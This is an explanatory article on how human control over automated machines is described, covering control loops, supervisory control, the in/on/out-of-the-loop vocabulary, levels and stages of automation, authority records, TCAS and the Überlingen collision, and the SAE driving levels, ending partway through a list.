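# Analogies and levels of automation: describing how much control people have over machines

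## What a description of human control has to say

Human control over a machine is a person's ability to direct what the machine does, and to change or stop it while it runs. People usually describe this control either by comparing the machine with something familiar, such as a hand tool, a horse or an autopilot, or by placing it on a numbered scale of automation. Specifications, product names, laws and court cases rely on such descriptions, which can be accurate about one aspect of control but omit a more important one.

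In the ordinary sense of the word, a person controls a hand saw, a car on cruise control and a robot on a distant spacecraft. The saw moves only when the carpenter pushes it, and the carpenter feels the blade bind, sees it wander off the pencil line and corrects it on the next stroke. The driver has handed over only the job of holding the speed, still steers, and can take the job back by tapping the brake. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, uses cruise control as its example of automation that merely assists, since a skilled driver can regulate speed perfectly well by foot but sometimes prefers not to.

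The robot's operator, on Earth, can order it to do anything it is able to do. The operator has as much right to command as the carpenter does, but much less control because of the communication delay, which runs from several minutes to several hours on a long-range space flight. If a signal takes ten minutes each way, the operator sees the robot as it was ten minutes ago, and an order to stop takes another ten minutes to arrive. A robot that starts to slide into a crater will therefore slide for at least twenty minutes before an order to stop can reach it.

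Control therefore has at least three parts. *Feedback* is what the person sees, hears or feels of the machine's state, its actions and their effects. *Speed* is how fast events unfold compared with how fast the person can notice, decide and act. The important measure of speed is the time budget, which runs from the first available sign of trouble to the last moment when intervening can still prevent harm. *Authority* is the power to start, approve, veto, override or stop an action, and to have one's command prevail when commands conflict.

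A person can have one of these without the others. A passenger in the front seat sees the road as well as the driver does, and may notice a hazard sooner, but has no brake pedal. A guard with an emergency stop button in a windowless room has authority but no way of knowing when to use it. So anyone who reads that a person "controls" a machine should ask what the person can perceive, whether there is time to act on it, and whose command takes precedence. Hawley and colleagues cover much the same ground in a guideline for designers. It says that a system should always give clear feedback on what the operator's actions have caused, respond with as little delay as possible, and leave no doubt about whether the person or the computer is in charge of a given action. The system's delay is only part of what speed means here, since an operator may have no time to think even when the system responds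 instantly.

### The control loop and the supervisor

Engineers picture control as a loop in which a person or device senses the state of things, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which begins the next round. With the saw, the loop runs through eye and hand. In a control room, displays show the operator what the machine is doing, the operator decides and moves a control, the machine changes, and the displays change with it. Such a loop is called "closed" because following it from any point leads back to that point. A toaster on a timer runs "open loop" because it heats the bread for two minutes whether or not the bread is burning.

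Most machines involve several loops at once. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes three nested loops in driving a car. In the innermost loop, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates, over milliseconds to seconds. In the middle loop, the driver changes lanes and negotiates intersections, over seconds to minutes. In the outermost loop, the driver chooses a destination and route, over minutes to hours. Cruise control takes over part of the innermost loop by measuring and correcting the car's speed, and leaves everything else to the driver. The statement "the driver is in control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loop.

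In *supervisory control*, a computer runs the inner loop and a person looks after the outer ones. The person sets goals, watches and intervenes, while the machine handles moment-to-moment control. The idea grew out of the spacecraft problem. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested dividing the intelligence needed for control between the people on the ground and the systems on board, so that the vehicle would not have to wait for instructions from Earth at every step.

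The name "supervisory control" comes from a comparison that William Ferrell and Sheridan made in 1967. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain it in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions. The staff also summarize detailed results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved. Orders and information move in roughly the same way when a computer takes the place of the staff.

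The comparison also illustrates a problem with feedback, because the manager knows only what the summary includes. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the computer may be checking its actions against sensors as it goes, or may be working through detailed commands with no check at all, and that the supervisor may be unable to tell which. The comparison doesn't cover speed. A manager can often wait until the next day to look into a problem, but someone supervising a chemical plant may not be able to.

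Supervisory control can be simple and can involve a machine with almost no intelligence. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The operator has feedback from seeing the passenger, enough speed to respond because the doors move slowly, and authority because the button overrides the closing mechanism.

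Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions. With the robot, they look like this:

- **Plan:** decide which rocks the robot should visit and what risks to accept.
- **Teach:** program that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break in to stop the task, give new instructions or take over by hand.
- **Learn:** use the experience to plan better next time.

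These functions repeat at different intervals. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, because the machine needs a new goal, and this happens over longer intervals. Learning feeds into planning over the longest intervals.

The five functions help clarify a word like "supervised". Operators supervise a nuclear power plant, but Sheridan and Hennessy note that in an extreme emergency an electronic trigger inserts the boron rods and injects the coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions, and they handle less threatening failures entirely. So the people who plan and monitor don't always intervene first. Who does what depends on whether the plant is starting up, running normally, in trouble or under repair, so a description of normal running alone omits what happens when the plant is in trouble, which is what most readers care about.

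### In, on and out of the loop

A much shorter way to describe human control is to say whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. A person *on the loop* can watch and stop actions. A person *out of the loop* can do neither while the machine runs. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorts robotic weapons this way, by whether they select targets and deliver force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human input.

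These categories describe a person's authority over a weapon, and Human Rights Watch recognized that someone can have that authority with little real control. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be out of the loop. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons, as saying that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were a mere "rubber stamp".

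The Patriot air defence missile shows how much the phrase "a human is in the loop" can leave out. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. They say it also engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in the war that began in 2003, and they attribute these engagements to misclassified radar tracks. By everyday standards, a spokesman could truthfully have said that humans were in the loop, although strictly they were "on the loop" because they were monitoring the system.

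If the crew had been required to approve every launch, they would have been in the loop in the strict sense and had more authority. But they would not have had more time to examine a track, and unless their displays offered some independent sign, they would not have seen that a track labelled as a missile was really a friendly aircraft. The increasing speed of approaching threats was a main reason for automating these engagements, and it also left the crew less time to correct the automation's errors.

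Vocabulary also differs between fields. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compares its own terms with those of a Pentagon directive. The directive calls Human Rights Watch's "human-on-the-loop" weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. A reader who takes "autonomous" to mean "beyond human intervention" will therefore misunderstand the directive.

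In driving research, the loop has more to do with hands and attention than with approval. Merat and colleagues, a group drawn from universities, carmakers and government, disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. Some authors put a driver out of the loop once the hands leave the wheel and the feet leave the pedals, others only when the driver stops monitoring the system and the traffic. The group settled on definitions based on physical control of the vehicle and on how far the driver must, and can, monitor the situation. A driver who reads a phone while the car steers itself, but could take the wheel at any moment, is on the loop by the weapons definition and out of the loop by a definition based on monitoring. Both uses are defensible, so it is better to state what the person must do and can do than to rely on the preposition.

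### From a list of strengths to a graded scale

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers began with displays and controls, then modeled the whole closed loop, including the operator, and later turned to computers that aid the operator's decisions or carry them out.

The best-known product of the early years is a list of what people and machines each do better, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 in a study of air traffic control. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant things they learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then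 erasing it, and deducing consequences from rules. The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever does it better.

The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls Fitts's list out of date because sensors and computers now outdo people in several of its categories, and adds that international meetings have failed to agree on a replacement. Better entries would not have met an earlier objection from the researcher Nehemiah Jordan, who argued in 1963 that people and machines should complement each other, performing tasks together, and that comparing them was the wrong starting point. His objection is the more serious one for a description of control. Fitts's list can help someone decide who gets a job, but it doesn't show which one prevails when a driver and a cruise control share the job of setting the speed.

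Sheridan complained that laymen saw a system as either manual or automatic, when automated systems that leave the operator no work are rare. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) countered that view with *levels of automation*, a ten-step scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Critics later objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was never meant to. A level describes how a task is divided between a person and a machine, not whether that division is good.

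### Who relies on the description

A usable description of a basic cruise control might read as follows. The system measures the car's speed and adjusts the engine to hold the speed the driver has set. It does not detect traffic ahead. The driver steers and watches the road throughout. The speedometer shows the actual speed, and a dashboard light shows that the system is on. Pressing the brake switches the system off at once. This description covers feedback, speed of intervention and authority without technical terms, and different readers will need different parts of it.

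Designers must be able to work out from the description which signals the person needs, how quickly an override must take effect, and what the machine does when it receives conflicting commands. Buyers need to know how many people the system will require and how skilled they must be. The word "automatic" is a poor guide to either. Hawley and colleagues report that automation frequently increases the training operators need, partly because they have to master both the automatic and manual modes. They also report that the automatic mode deprives operators of practice in the manual one, and cite a 1983 survey of users which found that automated systems rarely lived up to the initial claims made for them.

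Users must be able to tell what they should watch and when they should act. Merat and colleagues say that both the manufacturer's intended use and the driver's understanding of the system's capabilities and limits matter. A description can state the intended use correctly and still leave the driver misunderstanding the system. Regulators need testable wording that lets them decide whether two products fall under the same rule. For example, "The driver can stop the vehicle within two seconds of a warning" is much easier to test than "The driver supervises the system."

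Courts use a description of human control after something has gone wrong, to work out who could have prevented it. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. It found every option unsatisfactory, because holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and nobody can punish a robot. If a person held a veto, that settles who had authority, but a court would still need to know what the person could see at the time and how long they had to act before it could fairly treat the failure to use the veto as a fault.

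## Recording who may decide and who may act

A person may be able to veto one part of a machine's job but have no say over another. Designers assign most of this authority before anyone uses the machine, so it is the easiest part of a description to get right and a sensible place to begin.

### The ten levels

People who want to record who may decide and who may act usually choose Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, which took up a small part of their 188-page report. Later writers mostly use the shorter wording from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table closely follows that wording and adds what changes at each step.

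| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Starting point: the person finds the options, selects one and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The computer generates the options |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | The computer discards some options |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The computer selects, and the person may ignore the selection |
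| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the human approves | The computer acts, but only with approval |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | Approval gives way to a veto |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The veto goes, and the person learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The person has to ask for a report |
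| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer decides to | The computer controls the reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The person has no part in the decision and no report of it |

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to find its way around a wreck. At level 2 the screen shows the operator every passable route, at level 3 the best three, and at level 4 only one, which the operator is free to ignore. At level 5 the vehicle takes that route once the operator presses a button. At level 6 it sets off after, say, ten seconds unless the operator cancels. From level 7 up it sets off without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator is told.

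The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to anyone who later has to assign responsibility. If the operator has fallen asleep, the level 5 vehicle stays where it is, but the level 6 vehicle moves.

The 1978 and 2000 wordings also differ at level 6. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas in the 2000 wording the person has only a restricted time to veto. A system that gives its operator three seconds meets the 2000 wording but arguably fails the 1978 one, so a contract that cites "level 6" should quote the intended wording.

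A bigger difficulty is that the scale combines several questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer leaves open, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting, a form of feedback. Ordinary machines don't fit these levels neatly. Basic cruise control comes nearest to level 7, since it acts without asking and the speedometer shows the result. But none of the ten levels includes a right to interrupt an action under way, so the number omits what a driver most needs to know, which is that pressing the brake pedal interrupts the cruise control.

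The order of the levels is also doubtful. A level 9 hospital pump that alerts the nurse whenever its software rates a change as important may keep the nurse better informed than a level 8 pump whose log nobody opens. A level 6 system that allows an hour for a veto can give a person more say than a level 5 system that requires four hundred approvals a shift.

Several airlines had this problem when they based cockpit policies on levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on this for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The airlines first defined the levels rigidly, as a simple hierarchy. After training crews and flying with the definitions, several concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (which displays guidance for the pilot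 to follow) independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked from less automation to more. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

Even a well-ordered scale of authority would leave out what the authority covers. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, illustrates this with a business trip. A traveller can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday", or can specify the booking site, the non-stop flight, the car and the hotel. The assistant may have to submit each decision for approval, or may hand over a complete itinerary with tickets. It may be free to spend $5,000 of the company's money, or may have to ask about anything over $100. An assistant can gain independence in any of these ways without gaining it in the others, and the ten levels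 cover only approval.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

At the acquisition stage, a low level of automation might be a radar that sweeps the sky by itself. A higher level sorts or highlights what the radar finds, and a still higher level filters it, so the person never sees some of the data. At the analysis stage, a low level extends a trend to show where an aircraft will be in a minute, and a high level combines several measurements into a single warning. The ten-step scale belongs to the decision stage. The 2000 paper presents it as a scale for selecting decisions and actions, but people who quote the table often omit this restriction.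 At the action stage, the paper's example is a photocopier, which may leave the user to sort the pages by hand or may sort, collate and staple them.

The paper also offers a way to choose the levels. A designer proposes a level for each stage and considers how it will affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), habit of checking the machine, and skills that fade without practice. If these effects are acceptable, the designer asks how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would cause, then adjusts the levels and repeats the process. The paper accepts high automation of acquisition and analysis when the machinery is reliable, but is more cautious about the decision stage when errors would cause serious harm.

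Collision avoidance in airliners shows how the stages separate. Most airliners carry a system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control.

- It acquires information by sending out radio signals, to which the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. From the replies it works out their distance, height and rough direction.
- It analyses the information by estimating how soon each aircraft will come closest, and it announces "traffic" if one may become a threat.
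- It selects a manoeuvre, usually a climb or a descent. If the other aircraft has the same equipment, the two systems coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way. The crew then hears an instruction such as "Climb, climb."
- On many aircraft a pilot carries out the manoeuvre by hand. On some Airbus airliners the autopilot can fly it.

| Stage | A pilot flies the manoeuvre | The autopilot flies the manoeuvre |
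|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High |
| Selecting a decision | Level 4: the system suggests one manoeuvre | About level 7: the system goes ahead and tells the crew |
| Carrying it out | Low | High |

Giving each version a single number, 4 or 7, would hide what the two crews have in common. Both depend on the same sensors and the same arithmetic, and neither version detects another aircraft whose transponder has failed. A 4 would also overstate the pilot's freedom in the advisory version. A person may ignore a "suggestion" at level 4, but airline procedures tell pilots to follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Some of a pilot's authority therefore comes from these procedures and can't be determined by inspecting the machine.

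The opposite case, where two very different systems get the same number, is more dangerous. Two air defence systems might each fire only when an officer approves. In one, the crew studies the radar returns, identifies each object and marks the hostile ones, and the computer then proposes a launcher. In the other, the computer finds and classifies the objects, picks a target and proposes the launch. Both are at level 5. The first officer approves a judgement that the crew made and can explain, while the second may have only a label on a screen to go on, and could approve the kind of mistaken engagement that Patriot made. A profile of the four stages shows the difference, because automation of acquisition and analysis is low in the first system and high in the second.

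### Writing the authority record

Even four stages are rather coarse for a description that other people will rely on. Miller suggests that instead of calling the automation of information acquisition "high", one could write that the automation decides where to point the sensors and reports those decisions to the operator. Readers can check this longer description against the machine.

Miller would set authority separately for each task, using seven categories. With *full* authority, the machine plans and acts without reporting. With *inform*, it must report, but the supervisor cannot override it. With *override*, it reports and proceeds, but the supervisor can intervene. With *approval*, it needs consent before it acts. With *recommend*, it proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides who will execute it. With *monitor*, it watches the person work and offers criticism. *None* means that the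 supervisor has delegated nothing. Unlike the ten levels, these categories treat the right to intervene separately, and they do not depend on how many options the machine displays.

Miller's example is a drone mission to photograph a target. The machine might need approval to launch a drone, have full authority to fly it to the target, only recommend how to take the photograph, and have inform authority over the last part of the mission. No single level describes that arrangement. Writing it down also helps a designer notice that full authority over the flight, read literally, means nobody can recall the drone between take-off and target. That may be acceptable over an empty range, but someone should choose it deliberately.

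Policy and feasibility can limit an entry before the designer makes any choice. If military policy requires a human to approve every weapons release, the machine can have at most *approval* authority over that task. Feasibility is the limit when a system gives the operator no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, which leaves the machine with *full* or *inform* authority over them.

A record of authority can be made in four steps.

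1. List the functions, using the four stages as a check that none is missing. Split a function in two wherever its parts would have different answers.
2. For each function, write who can start it, veto it before it begins, override it while it runs, stop it, and change its goal. Overriding puts the person's command in place of the machine's, while stopping only ends the machine's action. In an aircraft that difference can be fatal.
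3. Write whose command wins if two conflict, and what the machine does if it receives no command at all.
4. Add the limits. These include the phase of the work to which the entry applies, any deadline for a veto, and what the machine may spend or use. In Miller's example, a machine may have full authority to use a drone that belongs to its own company of soldiers but need approval to use the battalion's.

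The entries should name roles, such as "either pilot" or "the shift supervisor", because "the human" doesn't identify which person is meant. Jamieson and Skraaning met this problem when they helped to develop operating concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to ask whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with an automated agent, and whether people should deal with many separate agents or with one that represented the rest. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation.

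Here is part of a record for the collision-avoidance system whose manoeuvres the autopilot can fly.

| | Selecting the manoeuvre | Flying the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The system, when it predicts a conflict | The autopilot, if it is on when the instruction comes |
| Who can veto it | The crew, only in advance, by choosing a mode that gives warnings without instructions | Either pilot, by switching the autopilot off |
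| Who can override it | Nobody can make the system select differently, but a pilot can fly differently | Either pilot, by taking the controls |
| Who can stop it | The system, when the conflict has passed | Either pilot |
| Who can change the goal | Nobody in flight | Nobody in flight, although a pilot can abandon the manoeuvre |
| Whose command wins | The system's instruction prevails over an air traffic controller's | The pilot's command prevails over the autopilot's |

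The Überlingen mid-air collision shows why the last row matters. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend, and seconds later their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They continued to descend. The cargo crew were also descending, as their own system had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. The German investigators found that the international rules on using these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. Everyone involved had some authority, but the crews lacked a clear, shared rule about which instruction came first. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

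An entry in the record can be correct but of no practical use. Miller points out that an override may come too late or make the system unstable, and leaves the supervisor to manage both problems.

### When the work does not divide

The record is based on the assumption that a task can be divided into functions, each with an owner. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) challenge that assumption in *Coactive Design*, arguing that when people and robots work together, the important design problem is how each depends on the other, and that neither levels of automation nor lists of who does what can capture it.

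A robot may have to open a door while its operator watches through a camera. The robot can close its gripper but is poor at finding the handle. The operator can find the handle at a glance, but only in an image that the robot sends, and cannot judge the distance without the robot's range sensor. Locating the handle therefore takes both of them, and a designer who records only "operator" for that task may forget to put the range on the screen. The robot can also benefit from help it doesn't strictly need. The operator might mention a loose cable that the robot has probably detected already, and a system with no channel for such remarks loses a simple safeguard against the robot missing something.

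Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues use a different table. For each task, the designer records how well each party could do it alone and how the other could help, rather than who owns it. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about it and direct it to do. This approach resembles the objection Nehemiah Jordan raised against Fitts's list in 1963, but adds a procedure.

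The criticism is strongest for *shared control*, in which person and machine act on the same control together. When a car nudges the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, both are steering, and the level of automation doesn't show which is in charge. The criticism is weaker for *traded control*, in which they take turns, because only one of them has the job at any moment. Yet even in shared control, one command has to prevail when the driver pulls left and the motor pulls right, and a designer has to decide how hard the motor may pull. The interdependence argument therefore does not remove the need for a record of authority, but it is a good reason to add a question to every row: what does the holder of this power need from the other party in order to use it? An officer who approves a missile launch, for example, might need evidence of what the target is that does not come from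 the software's own label.

### The advice to drop levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether. The Board is a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many of the military's own studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them not particularly helpful to designers and in some respects counter-productive.

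It argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. A system can be at several levels at once, because some functions may need a human in the loop while the computer handles others. Yet levels suggest that machine intelligence comes in distinct grades and that a vehicle can stay at one grade for a whole mission. When military programmes treated the levels as a ladder to climb, they produced machines with particular functions and neglected the whole system's ability to cope with trouble. The Defense Science Board linked autonomy added by designers without regard to the larger system to rising staff and training costs and to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire.

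The task force proposed examining every design from three perspectives instead of using levels. The first is what the computer does for each person in the chain of command, from the operator of a single vehicle to the leader who coordinates several and the commander of the mission. The second is how the division of work changes over time, since the right division at take-off may be wrong when the weather turns or a new target appears. The third is a set of five trade-offs. For example, a system tuned for the best result in expected conditions tends to be brittle in unexpected ones, and a system that plans efficiently may get stuck with the wrong plan.

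The criticism that a machine can work at several levels at once rules out a single number for a whole vehicle, but the four-stage model and a function-by-function record both allow for it. The criticism about time is harder to answer, which is why the fourth step of the record is to state the phase of the work. The proposed replacement is better for raising questions than for settling who may do what. An acquisition officer could examine a drone from all three sides and still not know whether the operator can call off an attack. The framework also still allocates functions to the computer or the operator, although it allows them to share, so part of the objection from Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues applies to it too.

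The advice had some effect. Bornstein (2015), the head of the Pentagon's research group on autonomy, started from the task force's definition of autonomy and its three-sided framework in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing to industry. Levels remained in use elsewhere, and the debate about them continued in journals. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported to working engineers on one part of that debate, a special issue on whether research methods were falling behind the vehicles companies were building.

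David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had worked on such scales and wanted to repair them, wrote the opening paper in that issue. Jamieson and Skraaning report his view that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where trust and teamwork also matter, and that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) again recommends that researchers describe how people respond to the various levels and use those descriptions to build more detailed design frameworks. He would keep the levels until something better exists, because they are handy and designers have little else.

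Jamieson and Skraaning would consider giving up levels of automation. They doubt, given some 65 years of attempts, that finer categories will predict human performance any better, and they think the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a faulty concept. They also cite a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, described how a technical group had reviewed two versions of the levels over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

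Sheridan's reply that the 1978 scale was not a design guide is fair to critics who fault it for failing as one. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. Neither point answers criticism of the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-wrote and which included criteria for choosing levels. Wickens (2017) defends that model more directly in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. Wickens combines stage and level into a *degree of automation*, a measure of how much of a task the machine does, and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the resulting trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design.

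Most of this dispute is about whether knowing the level of automation tells a designer how well people will perform. Someone writing a description doesn't need to predict that. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if researchers use separate hierarchies for each stage or function, they may end up describing one unique arrangement after another and lose the general predictions that designers want. That would be a serious failing in a theory of automation, but describing a unique arrangement is close to the aim of a specification, because a buyer or a court wants to know about a particular machine.

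A shared scale is still better than a record written from scratch for comparing products and writing common rules. Kaber's main example of a scale that has proved useful in this way is the set of driving levels adopted by SAE, the car industry's standards body. Jamieson and Skraaning think it remains to be seen whether those levels will work better on the road than levels did in aviation and drilling.

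## Classifying a car by the driving levels

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe a car's automation with a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from J3016, a standard that SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE largely adopted levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added Level 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. The latest revision appears to be *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE published on 30 April 2021 after developing it with the International Organization for Standardization.

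The driving levels classify a car by which parts of driving the machine performs, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps are mostly about options, permission and reporting. Anyone can work out a car's level from the answers to four questions.

### The four questions

The questions concern what SAE calls the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination, route and departure time. It covers the inner two of the three nested loops that Merat and colleagues described.

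Only sustained automation counts toward a car's level. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0. Basic cruise control is also at Level 0, even if it runs for hours, because it doesn't respond to other vehicles.

The questions go in this order:

1. Who does the steering and speed control? If the driver does both, the feature is Level 0. If the system does one of them, it is Level 1. If the system does both at once, go to the next question.
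2. Who watches the road and responds to what happens there? If the driver has to do any of this, the feature is Level 2. If the system does all of it, go on.
3. Who takes over if the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for? SAE calls this the *fallback*. If a person has to be ready to take over, the feature is Level 3. If the system can do without that person, go on.
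4. Does the feature work only within an *operational design domain*, meaning a particular set of roads, speeds, weather or other conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
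| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The table simplifies the column on watching and responding. A Level 2 system detects some things, such as the car in front, but cannot recognise or handle some other events. The driver has to handle those and, since nobody knows when one will occur, has to watch all the time.

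### Three features classified

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the car in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either feature alone is Level 1. When both run together, the system controls steering and speed, but the driver still has to watch for whatever it misses, so the combination is Level 2. A hands-free version is also Level 2 if the driver has to supervise it, because the definition doesn't mention the driver's hands.

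A small difference in wording can change a car's level. Lane *keeping assistance* typically nudges the car back only when it drifts towards the line. SAE International excludes it from the levels because the nudge is momentary, so a car using adaptive cruise control with lane keeping assistance is only at Level 1. The level can also change during a drive. If a camera fails and lane centring switches off while the cruise control keeps working, the car drops from Level 2 to Level 1 and the driver has to start steering at once.

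The second feature drives the car in motorway traffic jams, responds to the traffic by itself, and prompts the driver to take over when the jam clears. The prompt suggests Level 3, but a Level 4 motorway feature may also alert the person in the driver's seat before the motorway ends. If that person has fallen asleep, the Level 3 feature still depends on them to respond, while the Level 4 feature brings the car to what SAE calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder.

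Some Level 3 cars will stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights if nobody responds. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback. A feature that can pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but needs a person where there isn't one, also falls short of Level 4. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 evidently confused people, since SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists clarifying it first among the changes made in 2021. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, distinguishes the two levels by why a person might have to drive, which is to stay safe at Level 3 and to reach the destination at Level 4.

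The person in the Level 3 car is a *fallback-ready user*, who doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to notice a takeover request or an obvious fault. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. The user should notice a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

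The third feature is a driverless taxi that works only in a mapped part of a city. It does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop, but only within that limited domain, so it is Level 4. Waymo's taxis are a familiar example, and Božović (2026) classifies them as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*. A Level 5 taxi would have to drive wherever a typically skilled driver could, though it could still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm.

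The taxi's level depends on what its remote staff do. If the taxi stops in front of a large object, a remote worker might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the taxi to go on. SAE calls this *remote assistance*, and the taxi stays at Level 4 because it still does the driving. If the taxi sometimes needs a remote worker to take over the driving to get it to safety, it is Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers can't see which arrangement applies, so anyone classifying the taxi needs to know the operator's procedures.

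### What the level tells the occupant

Each level defines the occupant's role while the feature is on. At Levels 1 and 2, the occupant is the driver and has to supervise. At Level 3, the occupant may stop watching but must stay ready to drive. At Levels 4 and 5, the occupant is a passenger and may sleep.

A car's driving level gives less information about the occupant's authority. A feature at Levels 1 to 3 has to switch off as soon as the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay switching off, for instance until the car has left a tight curve or a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. Some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and the passenger may have only an emergency stop lever, or nothing. A higher level can therefore reduce people's authority as well as relieve them of a duty, and only an authority record like the one in the previous section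 will show how much authority they still have.

This may be one reason SAE International strongly discourages statements such as "the driver has control". It notes that "control" has different meanings in engineering, in law and in ordinary speech, and that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. It advises that anyone who uses the word should first describe the control system, including who has authority over what the designer has not already determined.

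The level also leaves out four things that an occupant would want to know.

- **Warning time.** A Level 3 system has to give its request early enough for the person to respond, and SAE expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. It sets no exact figure, and whether a given number of seconds is enough depends on evidence about people.
- **Quality of monitoring.** SAE considers checks on the person most useful at Levels 2 and 3, but no level requires them. One Level 2 car might track the driver's eyes while another only senses a hand on the wheel.
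- **Size of the domain.** A Level 4 feature may cover a whole city or a single car park.
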